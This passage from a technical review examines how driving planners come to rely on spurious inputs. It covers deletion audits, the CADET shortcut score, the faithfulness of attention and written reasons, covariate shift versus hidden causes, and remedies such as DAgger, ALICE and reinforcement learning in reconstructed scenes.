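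Part of the effect came from the number of road users deleted. Deleting all the irrelevant ones changed the error by 0.131 metres on average across the networks, and deleting all the relevant ones changed it by 0.145. When the researchers deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the change fell to 0.051 metres. The networks were therefore much more sensitive to a relevant road user than to an irrelevant one.

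Roelofs and colleagues suggest several explanations. The networks may have learned shortcuts, either by overfitting to details such as distant parked cars or by using other vehicles instead of the map to infer where the road goes. But nearly empty streets may also have been rare in training, and a poor prediction on an unfamiliar scene does not show that the network relied on the missing cars.

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, criticise both the labels and the deletions. The labels leave out indirect causes. In a queue of cars, for instance, labellers had to mark only the car directly in front, although a car further ahead can make the whole queue brake. Road users that are individually irrelevant may also matter together, so after a group is deleted, the recorded path may no longer be the right answer.

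To get a more reliable standard for judging prediction networks, researchers used a crowd simulator that could rerun each scene with one person removed. They compared each person's true effect on the predicted pedestrian's path with the effect implied by six networks. The errors were about 7 to 23 times as large for people who directly influenced the path as for irrelevant people. The networks mostly underestimated real influences, especially indirect ones. This suggests that ignoring causes may be a bigger problem than responding to irrelevant road users. However, the simulated pedestrians follow simple avoidance rules, so they may give a network fewer shortcuts to learn than real traffic does.

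Researchers have continued to use the Waymo labels. *Curb Your Attention* (2024) used the deletion test to evaluate a network designed to ignore irrelevant road users. Jost and colleagues applied the same test to two other prediction networks, MTR and EDA. Deleting irrelevant road users changed their errors by 12.7% and 17.0%, while deleting relevant ones changed them by 61.7% and 72.7%. Both networks were clearly more selective than chance, but they still responded to irrelevant road users.

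### How CADET scores and removes shortcuts

Human labels are slow to collect, and a new set of scenes needs new labels. *CADET* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the labellers with a rule that estimates whether an object could physically affect the car. The method requires no training and works on planners that represent each detected object as a separate vector, which it can remove before the planner produces its path.

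The method first measures each object's influence by removal, as above, and divides it by the largest influence in the scene:

Iᵢ = rᵢ / maxⱼ rⱼ

The most influential object therefore always scores 1. Next comes the physics prior, which estimates from 0 to 1 how plausible it is that the object matters:

ρᵢ = cᵢ · max(pᵢ, uᵢ) · wᵢ

Here cᵢ is the detector's confidence that the object is real, and pᵢ measures how much the object's position and expected motion overlap the car's driving corridor. The urgency uᵢ rises towards 1 as the time to a collision shrinks, and is 0 for objects not on course to collide. The weight wᵢ depends on the type of object and can be higher for pedestrians and cyclists. All of these come from the planner's detections and simple geometry, so a correlation in the training recordings cannot directly raise an object's prior.

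The combined score is high when the planner relies on an object that the prior considers implausible:

Sᵢ = Iᵢ · (1 − ρᵢ) · (1 + λσᵢ)

The last factor, a stability term, increases the score if the object's influence varies between environments (σᵢ), and λ sets the weight of this variation. A gate then sets the score to 0 for any object with a prior of at least 0.6, to protect likely causes. The method flags objects that score above 0.5. At test time it can also mask them, removing all the flagged objects and planning again.

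Guo and colleagues tested the score on SpurGen, a set of 400 artificial scenes in sunshine, rain and darkness. Its planner follows hand-written rules, so the researchers know exactly which objects are shortcuts. It brakes for vehicles and pedestrians that pose a hazard, but also for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards in sunshine. The table applies the formula, without the stability term, to the average values for each type of object.

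| Object | Role in the benchmark | Influence | Prior | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Shortcut in all conditions | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 | Flagged |
| Billboard | Shortcut in sunshine | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 | Not flagged |
| Vehicle in or entering the path | Cause | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.17, then 0 | Protected |
| Pedestrian | Cause | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.13, then 0 | Protected |
| Tree | Harmless | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Not flagged |

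The billboard's average is low because it has little influence outside sunny scenes, so the method can still flag it in some sunny scenes. The table also shows that the gate is unnecessary in these tests, because the factor (1 − ρᵢ) is enough to keep causes from being flagged. An object with a prior of 0.6 can score at most 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, which is below the threshold. The gate can matter only when the stability term raises the score by more than a quarter, and an audit of single frames cannot supply that term.

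Guo and colleagues compared the combined score with simpler rules. In the results below, precision is the share of flagged objects that were shortcuts, recall is the share of shortcuts that the method flagged, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence alone | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Physics prior alone | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Invariance test | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
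| CADET | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Influence alone finds most of the shortcuts but also flags real hazards. The prior alone flags every harmless tree, because it contains no information about what the planner uses. The invariance test looks for influence that changes with the weather or time of day. It misses the mailboxes and wrongly flags pedestrians, because the artificial planner is more careful around them at night. CADET's F1 stayed at 0.90 or above when the researchers added noise to the objects' positions, speeds and detection confidence.

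In a separate experiment, the researchers tested the stability term on 2,000 artificial objects to which they had assigned influence, prior and variability values. Adding the term raised F1 from 0.67 to 0.89, mainly by catching shortcuts that looked physically plausible but influenced the planner only in some environments. This shows that the formula works when the estimates of variability are good, but the experiment did not test how easily an auditor could get such estimates for a real planner.

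### CADET's audit of a real planner

Guo and colleagues also audited SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner trained on real driving, using 81 nuScenes frames with 4,016 detected objects. Objects with a high prior changed the plan by an average of 0.046 relative to the original, compared with 0.005 for objects with a low prior. The relevant, high-prior objects were about 9.5 times as influential, which suggests that SparseDrive mostly responds to objects that could matter.

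The researchers conclude that SparseDrive's spurious reliance is occasionally severe. When they took only the most influential irrelevant object in each frame, the average change was 0.048, about the same as for a typical relevant object. But this compares a maximum with an average. Frames contained an average of about 40 irrelevant objects and fewer than one relevant object, so the largest irrelevant influence would be fairly high even if the influences varied at random. Comparing the most influential object of each kind would be a fairer test.

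Because the method divides each object's influence by the largest in the frame, some object scores 1 even if removing it barely changes the plan. In a frame with no relevant object, the method will flag the most influential irrelevant one, however small its effect. An auditor should check the actual change in the plan before treating a flag as a fault.

CADET flagged 1.63 objects per frame, compared with 2.26 when objects were flagged by influence alone. Masking the objects CADET flagged raised SparseDrive's average path error from 0.89 to 0.96 metres and its collision rate from 0% to 0.08%. Masking by influence alone raised them further, to 0.99 metres and 0.16%. Guo and colleagues treat the small change in path error as evidence that open-loop scores cannot detect spurious reliance. A small change would also be expected if the flagged objects had little practical effect. Because the test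 was open-loop, it does not show whether masking improved the driving.

### A stability test that passes by construction

A tester can check whether masking has removed a planner's shortcuts by deleting the irrelevant objects from a scene and seeing whether the plan changes. A stability score of 1 means the plan does not change. The result depends on how the tester decides which objects are irrelevant.

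If the test uses the physics prior to choose which objects to delete, and the masking has already removed every object with a low prior, there is nothing left to delete. The plan cannot change, so the score is exactly 1 whatever the planner has learned. Guo and colleagues found this in their own benchmark, where masking by the prior alone scored 1.00 for all four versions of the artificial planner. They warn that such a score cannot be used to tell whether the masking removed a shortcut.

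The insertion test adds an irrelevant object that was not in the scene during the original audit. It runs the audit and masking with and without the object and compares the two plans. CADET's stability on the standard artificial planner was 0.98 in the original test and 0.97 in the insertion test. For a planner that relied more strongly on the mailbox, stability fell from 0.99 to 0.92. Without masking, the standard planner scored 0.82 in the insertion test, so CADET made it more stable. CADET flagged 80% of the inserted objects, and the ones it missed mostly had too little influence to reach the threshold.

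A bad method can score well even on the insertion test. Masking by the prior alone scored 0.99, but it removed 67% of all objects, most of which the planner had never relied on. CADET removed 13%. Masking by influence alone scored 0.97, but it removed real hazards along with the shortcuts. Before masking, the planner responded correctly to a change in a real hazard in 69% of scenes. This fell to 17% with influence masking and stayed at 69% with CADET. Reports of a stability score therefore need to include the share of objects removed and the planner's response to real hazards.

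The recorded nuScenes frames have no labels marking what is irrelevant, so the SparseDrive audit had to use the original test. Masking raised stability from 0.887 to 0.896. Guo and colleagues describe stability measured this way as an upper bound, so this very small gain is weak evidence of improvement.

### Where the physics prior can go wrong

CADET depends on a hand-designed prior. Its designers chose the width of the driving corridor, the weights for object types and the thresholds, and some of these choices could make the method remove a real hazard. Suppose a pedestrian is directly in the car's path at night, but the detector's confidence is only 0.3. With a type weight of 1, the prior cannot exceed 0.3. If the pedestrian is also the most influential object, the score is at least 0.7 and masking will remove the pedestrian, even though the planner was right to brake. Guo and colleagues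 argue that the gate prevents masking from removing a true cause, but this holds only when that cause has a high prior.

An object outside the lane can also be a good reason to slow down. A child standing on the kerb is not moving and is not on course to collide with the car, so the prior is close to 0. A higher weight for pedestrians makes little difference, because it multiplies a number near 0. The prior is also close to 0 for a parked van that might hide a pedestrian. It can also be low for the indirect causes that Rahimi and colleagues describe, such as a cyclist outside the corridor who forces another car into it.

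SpurGen contains no objects of this kind. It defines an object as irrelevant if it is stationary and well clear of the driving corridor, which is close to what the prior measures. The F1 of 0.92 shows that CADET can find shortcuts when that definition is right, but the benchmark does not show whether the definition is right on real roads.

The method also covers only what the planner detects as separate objects. Guo and colleagues open with the example of a planner that slows down near a particular building façade, but their audit of detected road users would not find that shortcut. The method doesn't test ego speed or the navigation command, which need their own tests, such as Tang and colleagues' false speed readings or the speed noise in *CausalVAD*. The SparseDrive audit could not have found copying from past motion, because the researchers cleared the planner's memory before each frame.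 The method can also miss a shortcut that depends on many objects together, because each one may have too little influence to reach the threshold.

For these reasons, CADET is more useful for listing suspicious objects than for repairing a policy automatically. A person reviewing the list can tell a flagged mailbox from a flagged child on the kerb, but a car that masks flagged objects while driving would mask both.

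### Attention maps and written reasons

Many developers look at a network's attention weights instead of removing inputs. These weights control how much information from each input the network mixes into its internal representation of the plan. Reading them requires only a single run, which takes much less computation than removing every object in turn. But information can enter the representation without changing the plan, so an input with a large weight may have little influence.

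Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tested how well attention in PlanT 2.0 matched the results of removal. They tried three ways of combining the attention weights from different parts of the network, and none reliably identified the relevant objects. The table shows the results for the method that added up all the weights. The recall and precision figures come from different settings, each chosen to maximize that measure.

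| Road | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one object selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, one lane each way | 98.3% | – | 27.9% |
| Straight, several lanes each way | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Intersection, one lane each way | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Intersection, several lanes each way | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

Attention usually focused on the object directly ahead. This works well on a simple road, where that object is usually the only one that can matter, but the low precision shows that the object attention picked out often had no measurable effect on the plan. In one scene, slow cars blocked both lanes, and attention picked out only the one in the policy's own lane. In another, at an intersection, it picked out a car ahead that was already leaving and missed one crossing the policy's path. The high noise floor probably explains some of the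 low precision, since objects with a modest influence counted as irrelevant. It does not explain the missed objects, because removing them changed the plan by more than the floor.

Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to affect the output most, have similar limits. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) points out that they show only the most prominent factor in a decision, but driving decisions often depend on several. Jost and colleagues cite earlier findings that some saliency methods mainly trace the edges in an image, regardless of what the network has learned. Both kinds of map can still suggest what to test. If a map highlights a billboard, the auditor can remove the billboard and see whether the plan changes.

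Some recent planners, called vision-language-action models, offer another kind of explanation by writing a short reason before they produce a path. For example, a model might write that the car should move right because a truck is blocking the left side of the lane. Manalu and colleagues tested whether the path depends on that text in four such models. They changed the meaning of the text, and used a paraphrase to account for the effect of wording alone. They compared each change in the path with the effect of blanking the cameras to put the results on a common scale.

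Changing the meaning of the written reasons had its largest effect in Alpamayo-1.5, where it was 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. In two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler had a larger average effect than changing its meaning. The written reasons therefore influenced the path somewhat, but much less than the images did.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each path went in the direction the text stated. AutoVLA's paths did in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset, but Alpamayo-1.5's did in only 71 of 155. They judged direction by where the path ended, so a car that moved right around a truck and then returned to its lane could count as a mismatch.

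Removing objects from the images avoids this difficulty. When the researchers erased an object cited in a model's explanation, the new explanation no longer mentioned it, but the planned path did not always change to match. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation first gave a stopped truck as the reason for moving right. After the researchers erased the truck, the explanation gave another vehicle as the reason for moving left, yet the planned path stayed almost the same.

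## Telling hidden causes from covariate shift, and training on the policy's own driving

An audit can show that a policy relies on the wrong input, but the remedy depends on why. De Haan and colleagues hold that such a policy has misidentified the causes of the expert's actions, so its developers need to find the right ones. Spencer and colleagues reply that in the well-known cases, the policy's own driving takes it into situations that the recordings hardly cover. They see no causal problem in these cases and hold that developers need to train the policy for those situations. Both groups agree that when experts acted on something missing from the recordings, the problem is causal and more data will not solve it.

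### The case for misidentified causes

De Haan and colleagues start from the puzzling finding that giving a policy more information can make it drive worse, as happened in GTA V when the policy also received the car's past positions.

They give the same explanation as for the brake light, that some inputs help predict the expert's action without influencing it. Because training rewards prediction, it does not distinguish these inputs from the real causes. Once the policy is driving, only the real causes remain a reliable basis for choosing actions.

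The causal account also covers failures unrelated to feedback, such as PlanT 2.0's swerving at cones, and it suggests a remedy that requires less help from the expert. With n separate inputs, there are only n yes-or-no questions about what influences the expert, while learning the right action in every situation the policy might reach can take a great many labels. De Haan and colleagues report that their search for the causes needed orders of magnitude fewer answers from the expert than DAgger, the standard method of collecting such labels.

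### The case for covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues start from the definition of confounding, under which an input s and an action a are confounded only if P(a | do(s)) differs from P(a | s). For the brake light alone, these probabilities differ: they are 10% and 95% in the earlier example. But the policy's observation also includes the hazard, and given the hazard, the expert's action doesn't depend on the light, whatever turned it on. The two probabilities are therefore equal for the full observation, so there is no confounding.

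Cloning would therefore recover the expert's rule with unlimited data, a flexible enough network and recordings that contain every combination of inputs. The brake-light recordings meet the last condition. They include a hazard without the light in 0.5% of frames and the light without a hazard in another 0.5%, and these frames show that the expert ignores the light. A network with limited data and capacity may still copy the light, because doing so is wrong only in these rare frames. Feedback makes such frames common when the policy drives.

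To support this, Spencer and colleagues cloned experts in seven standard control tasks from 25 demonstrations each. The clones averaged −107.8 in MountainCar, against the expert's −99.6, and 3,258 in Hopper, against 3,554. Both gaps were within the spread between runs. They also repeated experiments in which de Haan and colleagues had reported weak cloning, and got reasonable results with stronger optimisation and other types of network. This suggests that some of the original failures came from how the networks were trained. The results are weaker evidence about driving, because Spencer and colleagues consider these tasks too easy to show the errors that build up in real use.

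Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *LaWanle*, a study of why driving models fail at turns. They tested a planner called garage at simulated road junctions. When they placed the car where the human driver had been, the planned position two seconds ahead was more than a metre from the human path in 2–3% of frames. When garage drove on from its own positions, this rose to 12%. Part of the rise may occur because a car that is already off the path needs time to return, but the rise is what covariate shift predicts.

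Limited data cannot fully explain inertia, because Codevilla and colleagues found that it became more common as they added recordings. Spencer and colleagues can attribute this to a restricted model, but the policies also saw only a single image and their own speed, while the automated expert they imitated used information from the simulator. The condition that the learner observes everything the expert used often fails in driving.

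The two accounts are most similar when the recordings have no frames showing only the hazard or only the brake light. If the light always appeared in the same frame as the hazard, even unlimited recordings would fit "brake for the hazard" and "brake for the light" equally well. To tell the two rules apart, someone would have to switch the light by hand or ask the expert about a frame with only one of the two. Both groups accept that this takes new information. They differ mainly about recordings that do contain such frames, where de Haan and colleagues would search for the causes and Spencer and colleagues would give those frames more weight.

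### Three regimes and their error bounds

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems by whether the policy can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and whether the expert visits every situation the policy will reach. The bounds below limit the extra cost of a T-step drive when the policy errs on a fraction ε of steps. The number u is an upper bound on how much a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the cost is the number of steps on which policy and expert differ, u is 1.

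| Regime | Can the policy match the expert? | Does the expert visit the policy's situations? | Bound for cloning | Better bound | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not needed | Falls to 0 with enough data | – | More data and a broad enough model |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least rarely | The smaller of TCuε and T²ε | Tuε | A simulator |
| Hard | No | No | T²ε | Tuε | An expert who answers questions |

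At ten decisions per second, a drive of T = 1,000 steps lasts 100 seconds. If the per-step error ε is 0.0001, the bound T²ε is 100 wrong steps, while the bound Tuε with u = 1 is 0.1.

The difference comes from what happens after the first error. The chance of at least one error in 1,000 steps is about 9.5%, and the first error occurs about halfway through on average. If the policy never recovers, about 500 wrong steps follow, so the average across all drives is just under 50. The bound of 100 is a looser version of this calculation. If the policy recovers at once, the average is 0.1 wrong steps per drive. The average of 50 would look odd in a test report, because about nine drives in ten would have no errors and the tenth would continue to go wrong after its first error.

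The comparison makes the linear bound look better than it is, for two reasons. First, ε is the error on the expert's situations for cloning, but for the methods with the linear bound it is the error on situations the policy reaches, which may be harder. Second, if one wrong action can make a crash unavoidable, u may be as large as T, and Tuε becomes T²ε again.

The C in the table is the limit on the density ratio, which compares how often the policy and the expert are in the same situation:

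P(situation when the policy drives) / P(situation when the expert drives) ≤ C

In the brake-light example, a hazard with the light off makes up 0.5% of the expert's frames. A policy that copies the light never starts to brake. If hazards came and went regardless of what the car did, this policy would face a hazard with the light off in 10% of frames. The ratio is 10 / 0.5 = 20, and no other situation has a higher ratio, so C is 20. The policy's error on the recordings is 1%, so the upper bound on its error when driving is 20%. Its actual error when driving is 10%. If the expert had never faced a hazard with the light off, the ratio would be infinite and the problem would be in the hard regime.

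### DAgger and ALICE

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the usual method for the hard regime. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Andrew Bagnell published it in 2011. The developer clones the expert and then lets the clone drive. The expert labels each situation the clone reached with the action they would have taken. The developer adds these examples to the training data, retrains the policy on all the data collected so far, and repeats the process.

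Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026), in *OPTED*, write the objective as a search for the parameters θ that minimise

E over s ~ d_π of ℓ(π(o(s); θ), y*(s)).

Here s is a situation, o(s) is what the policy observes in it, and y*(s) is the expert's label for it. The only change from cloning is that the situations come from d_π, the distribution that the policy's own driving produces. A policy that brakes only when the brake light is on will approach a hazard with the light off, and the expert will label every frame "brake". After a few rounds, the light no longer predicts the label, even if nobody has identified the light as the problem.

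The method requires an expert to look at a recorded situation and give the right steering angle without feeling the car respond, which Spencer and colleagues consider impractical in many settings. They therefore propose ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), which needs only the original demonstrations and a simulator. Its simplest version runs the current policy in the simulator, estimates the density ratio for each recorded frame and multiplies that frame's loss by the ratio. It then trains a new policy and repeats these steps, because the new policy will reach different situations.

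In the brake-light example, suppose that the network can either copy the light, which is wrong in 1% of recorded frames, or use its own hazard recognition, which is wrong in 2%. With ordinary cloning, it will learn to copy the light. With the new weights, each frame with a hazard and no light counts 20 times, and frames with the light on have zero weight because the policy never turns it on. Frames with a hazard and no light make up 0.5% of the recording, so copying the light has a weighted error of 0.5% × 20 = 10%. The weighted error of hazard recognition stays at 2% if its mistakes are equally common with the light on or off, so the network will learn to use hazard recognition instead.

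ALICE's error grows with T rather than T², but it also includes the error in the estimated ratios. Density ratios are hard to estimate for camera images, and a single huge weight can dominate training, so Spencer and colleagues suggest shrinking the weights towards 1. A second version matches the situations that follow each action instead of the actions themselves, but it works only if the policy can always recover within a single step, which they admit is often a very strong requirement. The case for ALICE is mostly theoretical, because cloning already did so well on their benchmarks that ALICE had little room to improve on it.

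### When the expert knew something the recordings lack

If the expert responded to something missing from the policy's inputs, weighting the recordings or enlarging the network doesn't help. Spencer and colleagues accept that this is a causal problem and that the policy will do badly even with unlimited data.

Imitation is sometimes possible despite a hidden influence. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2020), Junzhe Zhang, Daniel Kumor and Elias Bareinboim call a problem imitable if the learner can match the expert's performance despite the missing variables. Spencer and colleagues cite the paper as showing that a policy is always imitable if the expert and the learner share a policy space. Otherwise, imitability depends on the causal graph. One sufficient condition is a "backdoor adjustment", in which the variables available to the learner block every path between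 the action and the outcome except those that run through the action's own effects.

Suppose a driver chooses between two equally good lanes on a whim. The learner can't observe the whim, but it affects only the action, so a learner that picks each lane as often as the driver did will do just as well. If the driver changes lanes on hearing a siren, the siren affects both the action and whether changing lanes is a good idea. A learner that can't hear the siren but changes lanes just as often will do so at the wrong moments. If flashing lights in the camera image always reveal the siren, the learner can use them to imitate the driver.

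A hidden variable adds another difficulty if its distribution changes between recording and use. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem for a context that stays fixed during each episode. The expert saw the context and the deployed policy can see it too, but it is missing from the recordings.

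For example, suppose some cities allow a turn on red and others forbid it, and the recordings do not show which city a drive came from. Drivers turned on red in 70% of cases. The recordings would look the same whether 70% came from cities that allow the turn and every driver followed the local law, or 70% came from cities that forbid it and every driver did the opposite. A learner that does not know the mix of cities or the goal of the driving cannot rule out the second explanation, and a policy based on it would be wrong at every red light.

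Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that such a pair of policies exists whenever the context does not affect how situations develop and has at least as many possible values as there are actions. The recordings alone are then useless for imitation. Imitation is much easier when the context, like ice, changes how the car moves but not what counts as good driving, because the recorded movements carry information about the context. In that case, any policy that reproduces the expert's overall pattern of situations and actions is optimal, provided that the recordings include every context the policy will encounter.

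A reward signal can help in the hard case because it shows whether turning on red was right. Tennenholtz and colleagues give an algorithm that combines rewards with the confounded recordings and prove it converges to an optimal policy. They tested it in simulated care and recommendation tasks, not in driving.

### Past data as an instrument

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, try to manage without rewards or further questions to the expert. They separate two kinds of hidden variable. The expert sees the first kind, such as the siren. Nobody sees the second, which acts as noise on both the situation and the recorded action, as a gust of wind might. They assume that the noise simply adds to the expert's intended action:

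aₜ = π_E(sₜ, uₜ) + eₜ

Here uₜ is what only the expert sees and eₜ is the noise.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the damage that noise can do. A driver corrects half a unit of steering for each unit that the car drifts sideways. The drift is s = z + e, where z is left over from earlier driving and e comes from the current gust. The gust also jolts the steering wheel in the direction of the drift, so the recorded steering is a = −0.5s + e. Let z and e be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The slope that cloning fits is

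Cov(a, s) / Var(s) = (−0.5 × 2 + 1) / 2 = 0.

The clone learns not to correct drift at all, and more recordings would only confirm the zero.

An instrument is a variable that affects the input but is unrelated to the noise and does not affect the action directly. The older drift z meets these conditions. The slope calculated with its help is

Cov(a, z) / Cov(s, z) = −0.5 / 1 = −0.5,

which is the driver's true rule.

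Shao and colleagues use the same idea for whole histories. If gusts last less than k steps, everything recorded up to k steps ago is unrelated to the current gust but still helps to predict where the car is now. They therefore look for a policy whose errors average zero for every such older history:

E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0,

where hₜ is the full history up to now. Their algorithm, DML-IL, first trains a model to generate the latest k steps from the older history. It then trains the policy on these generated histories instead of the recorded ones, which breaks the link between the current gust and the policy's input. The policy also uses the history to infer what only the expert saw.

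The experiments tested DML-IL on simulated ticket pricing and three simulated robots, with 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each. DML-IL earned the highest average reward of the learned policies, while ordinary cloning did little better than random actions in ticket pricing. DML-IL's advantage shrank as k grew from 1 to 20, because older history predicts the present less well. At k = 20 in ticket pricing, it did about as well as a method that ignores the information only the expert saw.

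The method has not been tested on driving, and its assumptions are demanding. The noise must be additive, and the developer must know how long it lasts, which generally cannot be verified from data. The error bound grows with T² and includes a term for any of the expert's private information that cannot be inferred from the history. A pedestrian hidden behind a van adds to that term however well the instrument works. The policy also receives its own history as input, so with limited data it may still learn to copy past actions.

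### Reinforcement learning in reconstructed scenes

Training on a policy's own driving used to require game-like simulators or dangerous road tests. Developers can now turn recorded drives into realistic simulations with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs that the simulator can quickly draw from new viewpoints. When the policy steers away from the recorded path, the simulator shows what the cameras would have seen from there.

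Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAD*, use such scenes for reinforcement learning, which they present partly as a remedy for causal confusion. They first trained a planner to imitate 2,000 hours of human driving. They then reconstructed 4,305 risky clips with dense traffic, kept 337 for testing and let the policy practise in the rest. A run ends with a penalty if the policy hits a moving road user or a fixed obstacle, or strays too far from the expert's path or heading. Imitation steps between the reinforcement steps keep the driving close to human style.

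| Reinforcement steps per imitation step | Collision ratio | Average distance from the expert's path (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.229 | 0.238 |
| 2 | 0.137 | 0.274 |
| 4 | 0.089 | 0.257 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.323 |
| Reinforcement only | 0.143 | 0.345 |

The best mixture cut collisions by about 60%. Another of their experiments is relevant to the covariate-shift account: when they removed only the penalty for hitting moving road users, the collision ratio was 0.238, no better than with imitation alone. That policy still practised in situations created by its own driving, so such practice was not enough without a training signal for how to respond to other road users.

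Gao, Chen and colleagues report fewer collisions, but they did not test which inputs the policy relied on before or after training, so their results don't show that it had learned the right causes. The other road users replay their recorded movements and never react. The researchers also report that pedestrians, dark scenes and views the cameras never recorded still look imperfect.

### Corrected rollouts

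Reinforcement learning needs many runs, and rendering camera images for each one is slow. Da Col and colleagues save most of this time with a modern form of DAgger. They first train a teacher by reinforcement learning in a simulator without images, where it sees the road map and the exact positions of other road users. The camera policy then drives in reconstructed scenes. From each situation the camera policy reaches, the teacher drives for a few seconds in the image-free simulator, and the teacher's path becomes the camera policy's training target.

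They applied this to two existing planners, LTFv6 and VaVAM, and tested them in 441 new 20-second scenes. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres from the recorded path. Otherwise, the score depends on the car's progress. The path error in the table is the open-loop distance from the human path over three seconds.

| Further training | LTFv6 score | LTFv6 path error (m) | VaVAM score | VaVAM path error (m) |
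|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 4.34 | 3.9% | 6.78 |
| Cloning on recorded paths | 12.8% | 0.60 | 25.2% | 4.43 |
| Own driving, steered back to the recorded path | 32.9% | 0.75 | 30.7% | 4.92 |
| Own driving, teacher's path (OPTED) | 41.8% | 1.67 | 37.1% | 6.20 |

Behavior cloning on recordings from the same kind of scene cut LTFv6's path error to a seventh but halved its driving score. The same training improved VaVAM. LTFv6 receives the car's speed and acceleration (its ego status) and VaVAM does not, so reliance on ego status as a shortcut could explain the difference. But the planners differ in many other ways, and Da Col and colleagues did not test this explanation.

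Leaving out speed also causes problems. At motorway speeds, VaVAM planned paths slower than the car was moving, and the controller turned the implied braking into swerves. A controller that limits combined braking and steering raised VaVAM's score from 37.1% to 50.6%.

In a separate experiment with object lists instead of images, OPTED needed about 6,800 runs to reach 95% of the teacher's score, while reinforcement learning needed 6.2 million. Two teachers with memory scored higher than the memoryless one, but their students drove only 66% and 56% as far per infraction as their teachers did, compared with 90% for the memoryless teacher's student. Da Col and colleagues explain that a student cannot reproduce decisions that depend on the teacher's memory. This memory is in effect a hidden variable, which they removed by changing the teacher.

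In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrected only the steering. They started from openpilot, a driver-assistance system that keeps its lane and follows the car ahead but cannot turn at junctions. They froze its vision network and trained 5% of its parameters. Whenever the policy drifted in simulation, a teacher with access to the map supplied a path back to the lane. The score in 433 scenes, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.377 for the original system to 0.766 after training on recordings and 0.907 after training on the policy's own driving.

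Removing the corrected examples from the final training lowered the score by 0.117. In an earlier version, directly imitating the human recordings of the training scenes lowered it by 0.071. Gao, Liu and colleagues point out that when the policy is somewhere the human never was, the recorded path is for a different place and moment.

Training the policy on its own driving did not reduce collisions with whatever was in front, which occurred in 15 scenes both before and after, because the teacher gave no signal to slow down. Openpilot's original estimate of the vehicle ahead and a hand-written speed rule prevented most such collisions. Without the rule, they occurred in 76 scenes. As with the missing collision penalty in RAD, the policy improved only in the behaviour that the training signal covered.

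Turns remain difficult. Gao, Gao and colleagues also trained openpilot this way and tested it on 269 turns from three simulators. In the simulator used for training, it passed 19% of turns at first, 51% after training on recordings and 76% after DAgger. In the other two, it passed 56% and 47% after DAgger, while replays of the human drives passed 88–89%.

Small errors in direction cause many of the failures. Rotating the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to a junction made three planners fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed. Correcting the planned direction, usually by less than 2 degrees, fixed about half of the failed turns tested, whereas random rotations of the same size fixed almost none. After extra training on recoveries from artificial deviations, a policy recovered from 23 of 27 such deviations, compared with 14 for a policy trained equally long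 without them. But the extra training did not increase the number of turns the policy passed when it drove by itself, so artificial mistakes were evidently a poor substitute for the policy's own.

### Which shortcuts this breaks

Training on the policy's own driving can stop it from relying on a shortcut that works only while the expert is in control. The previous action, the brake light and zero speed at a red light all predict the expert's next action because they reflect the expert's last one. When the policy drives, these inputs reflect its own choices instead, and a teacher's corrections or a penalty can train it not to rely on them. But the training signal has to cover the decision that the shortcut affects. Steering corrections like those in *Lao Siji* will not teach a policy to stop using its speed as a reason to brake.

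Shortcuts that come from the scene can survive, because a reconstruction contains the same coincidences as the original recording. If cones always stand in front of a blocked lane, they will do so in every simulated run too, and a policy that swerves at cones will receive the full reward. Reinforcement learning may also fail to correct needless braking. None of RAD's four penalties applies to a car that stops for no reason, unless a replayed car hits it from behind. Only the imitation steps discourage such a stop, and they use the recordings from which the policy may have learned the shortcut.

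A teacher can remove some of these shortcuts. If human drivers happened to brake near mailboxes, a teacher that sees only the map and other road users will drive past them, and its labels will contradict the habit. *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no human actions. Its teacher learns by driving among copies of itself in a simulator without images, and a vision network then learns to reproduce the teacher's choices from 1.83 million recorded frames. The resulting policy matched or beat earlier end-to-end planners in HUGSIM. But if pedestrians in those frames nearly always appear at crossings, the vision network can still learn to recognise the crossing instead of the pedestrian.

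If the teacher sees more than the policy does, the problem of hidden causes returns. A teacher that sees the pedestrian behind the van will brake, and the policy can again link the braking only to the van. Training on more of the policy's own driving does not help unless the pedestrian comes into view early enough on some of its paths. Da Col and colleagues suggest limiting the teacher to what the policy can see, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their expert.

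Simulators also add shortcuts. Replayed cars arrive at the same moment on every run, so a policy can learn when a gap will open instead of watching for it. The scoring in *Lao Siji* ignores traffic lights, and a car that stops correctly but sets off late may be hit by a replayed car behind it, so training there can teach a policy that waiting is dangerous. A policy may learn to recognise flaws in the simulated images. Da Col and colleagues froze the vision networks partly to prevent this.

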